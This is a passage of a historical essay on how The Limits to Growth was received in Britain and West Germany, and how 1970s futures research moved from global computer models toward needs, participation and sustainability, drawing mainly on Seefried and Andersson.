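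Left-wing critics asked who would lose out if growth ended. The Sussex group argued that without growth, wealth would never be distributed justly within or between countries. Hans Magnus Enzensberger, a West German writer, observed that the Club's businessmen were rich enough to question growth. Gerhard Kade, a neo-Marxist economist, suspected them of wanting to protect the capital of the richer classes. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung pointed out that people in Calcutta had long lived with overcrowding and pollution, which the Club had discovered only when they reached the rich. Latin American scientists had raised a related objection at a Club seminar in Rio de Janeiro in 1971, before the report was published, and some later built their own model.

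Distribution is a more serious problem for the report than suspicion of the Club's motives, which proves little because rich people can be right about limited resources. Meadows and colleagues had written that equilibrium must not preserve existing inequalities and that food for everyone should come first, but their model treated the world as a single unit. Even in the most successful run, equal shares would have cut Americans' income by about half, and the team did not explain how Americans might be persuaded to agree. Peter Menke-Glückert, a West German official and futures researcher, proposed that industrial countries should give up growth in favour of poorer ones, an idea Seefried calls utopian.

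### The oil crisis and the two governments

In late 1973 the oil-exporting countries chose to raise prices and cut production. Their wells had not run dry, but to many people the crisis seemed to confirm the report, and Pestel told an interviewer that one could only be glad it had happened now. The crisis showed how much industrial countries depended on a few suppliers, a danger that World3 could not represent because it treated resources as a single stock. It strengthened criticism of growth only briefly, because zero growth began to look like a threat to jobs as the economy shrank and unemployment rose.

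Heath's government had been thinking about dependence on suppliers before the crisis. It set up a committee of officials from several ministries to study future world trends. In her 2011 article, Seefried writes that Forrester's book and the *Blueprint* prompted the committee, but in her 2015 book she names the *Blueprint* and *The Limits to Growth*. She dates the committee to 1971–2 in the article, and if it began in 1971, only Forrester's book of these works can have prompted it. The officials identified population growth in developing countries and Britain's reliance on imported food and raw materials as the two main problems. Criticism of growth played no part in their work.

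The report gained acceptance in West Germany, though the government was slow to accept it. In the spring of 1972 officials preparing for the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm agreed that the report did not match the government's views. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the interior minister, still held in April and May that environmental protection did not impair growth. In June he told the Stockholm conference that governments must recognise a tension between the two. Menke-Glückert, who worked in his ministry, had written part of his speech.

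Officials remained cautious about changing policy. When planning officers from the ministries discussed the report in 1972, the draft minutes recorded that prevailing ideas of growth needed revision. The official version added that everyone agreed not to give up growth.

In January 1973, *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story claiming that criticism of growth had reached politicians' offices. Seefried finds this partly true. Eppler turned development aid toward the basic needs of the poor. Hans-Jochen Vogel, the minister for urban development, suggested gradually removing cars from city centres, but dropped the idea after criticism. Seefried concludes that "quality of life" had some influence on policy but also served as propaganda, and that the government did not fundamentally change course.

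The report may have harmed environmental policy. Helmut Schmidt, then minister for economics and finance, asked his officials to assess it. One of them wrote that further environmental protection could only come at the expense of productive investment, and Schmidt underlined the sentence. He became chancellor in 1974, and Eppler resigned that year over cuts to the aid budget. In 1975 the cabinet met representatives of industry and the unions, and decided to give more weight to the economic costs of environmental measures and to allow exceptions to the rule that polluters pay. Seefried thinks the assessment probably contributed to this decision. The recession alone might have been enough to cause it, but the episode shows that politicians could accept that growth conflicted with protecting the environment and still choose growth.

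### Why the two countries reacted differently

Seefried finds the West German debate more excited, more ideological and more fearful than the British one. She points to a pragmatic British attitude toward forecasting, reinforced by the memory of Malthus's mistake. Freeman thought the "almost Messianic faith" in system dynamics was typically American. The British left remained focused on jobs and wages because of industrial conflict, while officials focused on imports because Britain was a trading nation. Britain also had many well-connected environmental organisations. Groups such as the Conservation Society wanted to ration scarce resources but not to abandon industrial society, so the People Party failed to win them over.

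Seefried adds in her 2015 book that West German futures researchers had no planning tradition of their own untainted by the Nazi period. They had therefore relied on American systems analysis, and the MIT model impressed them. Critical futures research was also unusually strong in West Germany, and its followers could read zero growth as an argument against capitalism. Seefried also suggests that the experience of dictatorship and exile had destroyed trust in gradual progress and made people more receptive to visions of catastrophe.

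This last explanation is the hardest to test. The report had a similarly strong effect in the Netherlands, which had no comparable dictatorship of its own. Since the Dutch debate was less apocalyptic, the German past might explain the tone of the West German reaction, but not its strength. Seefried also argues that the trauma of German occupation made the French more attached to large-scale technology, so national trauma does not necessarily lead to fear of the future. The explanations for the British reaction are easier to support, because party records and government files show what concerned Labour and Heath's officials. But they also have to account for the *Blueprint*, which Seefried considers the most radical criticism of industrial society in the whole debate. Britain had radical critics of growth, but they found less support in the large parties.

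Most of the evidence on both sides comes from books, journals, party congresses and ministries. It can show which arguments organisations took up and sometimes, as with the two sets of minutes, what they preferred to leave out, but not how many people agreed. Someone who bought the book may have rejected it, and the SPD's slogan shows what its leaders expected voters to like, not why people voted for the party. Opinion polls from both countries would be a better guide to public opinion. They might show that ordinary Britons worried about growth as much as West Germans did, even though British politicians said less about it.

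## How the debate changed futures research and world modelling

Many of the report's critics objected to World3 but not to computer models of the world in general, and over the next few years several groups built their own. The historian Andersson (2019), in *The future of the Western world*, calls the result "a veritable war of models". The builders disagreed about economics and politics, but none of their models treated the world as a single unit, the feature of World3 that critics from poorer countries had attacked most.

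### Rival models

One rival to World3 came from inside the Club of Rome. Pestel, who had helped to get the money for World3, later recalled that he had already noticed its lack of regions at the Bern meeting of 1970. He also found the model too mechanical, because the relationships between its variables could not change and it left out social factors. He and Mihajlo Mesarović, who worked in Cleveland, built a model of interacting regions (seven according to Seefried, ten according to other accounts). Users could enter different aims and political decisions. The Volkswagen Foundation paid again, and the results appeared in 1974 as *Mankind at the Turning Point*, the second report to the Club.

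Seefried finds the new scenario hardly less apocalyptic than the old one, but Mesarović and Pestel proposed a different remedy. They contrasted exponential, "undifferentiated" growth with "organic growth", which gradually levels off and becomes more structured. Dividing the world into regions makes this workable, since some regions can grow while others slow down. The two men still wanted a "master plan" to bring it about, together with a new ethic in the use of materials. Pestel had thus dropped the demand for zero growth but kept the belief in global planning, which survived the quarrel over the first report, at least inside the Club.

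The Bariloche group, named after the Argentine foundation that paid for its work, made a more fundamental objection. It argued that scarcity was already a fact for two-thirds of the world's population, and that stopping growth would make existing inequalities permanent and, in Seefried's account of the charge, secure long-term Western domination. The MIT team had projected present trends forward, whereas the Argentines started from the goal of meeting basic human needs and built a model in which poor countries grew while industrial countries gave up further growth. Andersson describes the economic order they proposed as "essentially planned and directed".

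A model with its goal built in can show at most that the goal is attainable, not forecast what will happen. That would still be a serious answer to the MIT team, because it would mean that the obstacles were political rather than natural.

The Club took the objection seriously enough to let the group present its case at the annual meeting in Berlin in 1974. It then turned to the Dutch economist and Nobel laureate Jan Tinbergen. In his 1976 report to the Club, *Reshaping the International Economic Order*, he proposed giving poor countries control of their own natural resources and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC a new role in the world's financial institutions. This was very different from the "world planning" by four industrial powers that Peccei had proposed in 1969, though Seefried thinks the West still dominated the Club.

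In Britain the Sussex group, which had found World3 too sensitive to its data, joined a research unit in the Department of the Environment to build a model called SARUM. It had more feedback loops than World3, included prices, allowed one raw material to replace another and distinguished industrial from developing countries. Its curves were fairly stable, and only a few quantities changed them much, mainly world population and trade barriers. The team concluded that trade barriers could cause a worldwide food catastrophe. Seefried sees a hidden value judgement here, and points out that the government's report on future world trends, which drew on the model, suited the interests of a trading nation.

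Pestel's model supported planning, the Argentine model supported redistribution and the British one supported free trade. This is good evidence for Seefried's general view that researchers' backgrounds shape their findings about the future. It doesn't prove any of the three wrong. Trade barriers, for example, may well cause hunger even if that conclusion suits a trading nation.

In 1976 and 1977 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), the East–West institute near Vienna, held symposia, some of them with the Club, where modellers compared their methods and the assumptions built into their world models. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, a historian whom Seefried cites, argues that the institute helped knowledge cross Cold War borders and opened up a future that East and West shared. The institute also helped to split the field. The modellers at these meetings formed their own network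 and increasingly called their work "global modelling" instead of futures research. Most other futures researchers were by then moving away from computers.

### Human needs

Their main organisation was the World Future Studies Federation, founded in Paris in May 1973. That autumn 120 people from Western, socialist and developing countries met in Rome to discuss "Human Needs – New Societies – Supportive Technologies". Peccei and Gabor sat on the scientific committee, Goldsmith and Schumacher spoke, and the Sussex group presented its criticism of World3. Ecology was now part of almost every discussion. Kahn, Helmer and Steinbuch, leading figures of the technological wing, did not attend.

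The participants tried to define needs. P. R. Bize, a psychiatrist from Paris, argued that needs arise when people have too little or too much of something, measured against a biological or social norm. Meeting the need brings pleasure and a new balance, and failing to meet it causes physical or mental disorder. This resembles a negative feedback loop, so cybernetic ideas were still in use even though the subject had changed. Pavel Apostol of Romania stressed people's freedom to choose which comforts they valued. Jan Danecki of Poland wanted to improve the economy, society and the environment as one system, and thought socialist states could do this more easily because they had no powerful interest groups. Elise Boulding, a sociologist married to Kenneth Boulding, called for a return to religion and doubted that anyone could forecast the future precisely.

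Seefried attributes the popularity of "need" to its many meanings. It could justify lower consumption in rich countries and more growth in poor ones. As with "qualitative growth", people could agree on the word without settling how much the rich would give up. A conference held for the Federation by the Berlin Centre for Futures Research in 1975 addressed that question more directly. Menke-Glückert, then the Federation's secretary-general, proposed a "social minimum" of food, shelter, health, work and education for everyone, and a "social maximum" above which no country and few people should rise. The maximum raised the same problem of enforcement as the MIT team's equilibrium.

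The turn to needs also brought futures research closer to development policy. In April 1972 Mahbub ul Haq, a senior World Bank official, said that planners should start from the "basic minimum needs" of the poorest 40 to 50 percent of a country's people and worry less about its growth rate. Seefried believes that the debate about *The Limits to Growth* greatly boosted such ideas. It can hardly have started them, since ul Haq spoke only weeks after the book appeared, and a paper at the United Nations had suggested in 1970 that growth should serve only as a rough indicator. In 1974 the UN General Assembly, where former colonies now had a majority, voted for a "New International Economic Order" that included a right to development.

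Futures researchers now thought less about East and West and more about North and South. Seefried calls this shift the global turn, and describes it as "glocal" where researchers thought about the world but wanted to act locally. In 1977 Mahdi Elmandjra of Morocco became the Federation's president. In the 2024 edition, Seefried stresses that researchers from poorer countries used the international networks to advance their own knowledge and interests. She also says she used no primary sources from those countries. Her evidence can therefore show what these researchers said at international meetings, but it reveals much less about what they wanted from the field or what the field meant in their own countries.

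Jungk's future workshops were the clearest local version of the new approach. They combined brainstorming with the Delphi method, RAND's systematic poll of experts, but people affected by a social problem took the experts' place. The participants discussed the problem, collected ideas for solving it and then examined how to put those ideas into practice.

The Federation also praised participation but found it harder to practise. For the Rome conference, the organisers asked twenty experts to propose topics, then sent the programme to a hundred more people for additions. Menke-Glückert drew up a list of basic needs in 1975, but in 1979 he declared that "only the people themselves can define properly their basic needs".

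### The Berlin Centre's failed projects

In West Germany, futures researchers also lost confidence in large models because their own clients rejected them. Koelle, an aerospace engineer who had worked for NASA, chaired the Berlin Centre, which was founded in 1968. He thought systems analysis could support political decisions in almost any field. Willy Brandt's government, which took office in 1969, wanted to modernise its planning, and a member of the Chancellery's planning staff thought the Centre's expertise was unique in the country.

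One project, the Berlin Simulation Model (BESI), was meant to give politicians early warning of trouble in a large city. Koelle and seven colleagues planned to divide the condition of the city into sectors and describe each with indicators. Politicians would set a target for every indicator, a date for reaching it and a threshold. The system would warn them when an indicator was close to crossing its threshold, and simulate the effects of decisions they were considering. The team even considered breaking the mayor's policy statement into variables. For Koelle, describing the city thoroughly was "primarily a question of applied effort". A federal reform group stopped funding the project in 1972 and the West Berlin government did so in 1974, and the model never got beyond its pilot phase.

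The Centre received two million marks for the other project, which was supposed to improve planning in the federal administration. Its core was an information system for all the ministries. To learn how officials prepared decisions, the Centre sent four of its staff to work in four ministries for three months. They were to observe and interview their colleagues and turn the results into data. The researchers also wanted to measure how much discretion officials had, so that ministers could control them more closely. The officials resisted, complaining that the researchers lacked administrative experience. The man who had first welcomed the Centre now found its texts unintelligible. The reform group preferred a study by the consultants McKinsey, whose approach it considered "pragmatic".

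Seefried blames the Centre's belief that it could capture political decisions completely and express them in numbers. The explanation is convincing for the ministries, where the researchers' methods and language caused much of the resistance. But the planning department had other problems. Ministries feared for their influence, Helmut Schmidt blocked the joint planning of tasks and budgets, and by the summer of 1971 there was not enough money for all the planned reforms, so a better model might also have failed. BESI never went into regular use, so nobody found out whether its warnings would have been any good.

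Koelle still admired the method behind World3 while BESI was losing its sponsors. But the tone at the Centre had changed by 1975, when Rainer Mackensen, a sociologist and its new deputy chairman, wrote that improving many people's lives mattered more than an "impressive demonstration of technical capacity". He wanted futures research to prepare public decisions, with modelling as one method among several. Seefried calls this kind of change the pragmatic turn.

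### From qualitative growth to sustainability

The word "sustainable" comes from forestry, where it meant cutting no more wood than grows back in the same period. Meadows and colleagues used it in 1972 for a world system that could last, and Goldsmith wrote of a "sustainable society". The term did not catch on at first. Seefried attributes this to its link, in both books, with giving up growth, which most scientists and politicians rejected. The vaguer idea of qualitative growth was not tied to giving up growth, and with the turn to global justice it also came to include the concerns of poor countries.

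In Seefried's view, this broader idea of growth became the core of "sustainable development", which the World Commission on Environment and Development defined in its 1987 Brundtland Report as development that meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. The definition strongly resembles ideas from the 1970s. In 1973 Bombach had wanted a theory of qualitative growth to consider fairness between generations, and the word "needs" recalls the discussions of that decade. But to establish a direct influence, one would have to know what the commission's members had read and whom they had consulted, and Seefried's 2015 book follows the futures researchers closely only until the late 1970s.

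If Seefried is right, the word "sustainable" succeeded only after it had lost much of its original meaning. In 1972 it described a world in which population and capital had stopped growing, but by 1987 it described one that could go on developing, which governments could endorse without saying where the limits were.

### Crisis or learning?

Seefried ended her 2011 article by saying that futures research "was itself plunged into crisis". The field had depended on the belief that people could control society, and the debate about growth had helped to undermine it. Two years later she put more emphasis on the pragmatic, human-centred approach that followed. In the 2024 edition she calls this pragmatic turn "a learning process" and places it in a series of turns. The last is an economic turn in the late 1970s, when part of the Western field became interested in technological innovation as a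 source of growth.

The two accounts are compatible if the crisis concerned the field's standing and the learning concerned its methods, and there is evidence for both. The Federation's 1976 conference in Dubrovnik drew only 125 people, far fewer than Kyoto or Bucharest, and at the end of the decade Eleonora Masini, who ran the Federation's office, moved it into her own flat. In the 2024 edition, Seefried titles a section on the West German institutions of those years "Closing Doors". The learning may even have made the crisis worse, because governments have less reason to fund researchers who say that forecasts are uncertain and that citizens should decide than researchers who promise them control over the future.

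"Learning" also suggests that people changed their minds, and some did. Steinbuch, once sure of his predictions, said during the debate that nobody who claimed certainty about the future deserved to be taken seriously. Mackensen's paper is harder to judge, because he was new in his post and the Centre had lost clients. In the Federation, much of the change happened because people left, so the "turn" there reflects who took part as well as what they had learned. Kahn went on forecasting growing wealth until his death in 1983, and the modellers continued their work at IIASA.

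### Control and imagination

Andersson puts less weight on learning and more on conflict. Her 2018 book describes a struggle between people who wanted to control the future and preserve the existing order, and people who saw the future as a product of human imagination. Seefried thinks parts of this account resemble her own, but she objects when Andersson and others describe futures studies as purely a social science, because cybernetics and systems analysis depended on expertise from the natural sciences.

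They also differ over Interfutures, which the OECD started in 1975. Jacques Lesourne, a French engineer and systems analyst, directed a team of forty consultants who wrote scenarios for relations between industrial and developing countries. Andersson reads the project as an answer to two radical visions, the New International Economic Order and *The Limits to Growth*. The team countered both with a vision of an expanding world market under Western leadership, with continued extraction of resources. It treated the physical limits as something industrial countries could overcome, and worried more about the values and psychological reactions of their populations. The scenarios were a way to manage this future without planning it.

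Seefried mentions Interfutures more briefly and more favourably, as a sign that a more differentiated idea of growth had prevailed at the OECD. The final report of 1979 referred to physical limits and called for basic research on climate change. Yet its scenarios aimed at "sustained non-inflationary growth and full employment". The two readings are compatible, because the team took up part of the criticism of growth and used it to argue for more growth. Andersson explains better why the OECD wanted such a study in 1975, a year after the vote at the United Nations.

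Seefried's division between control and imagination fits the models less well. The Bariloche group imagined a radically different world and then proposed to plan and direct it. The Interfutures team used scenarios, a method for imagining several futures, to defend the existing order.
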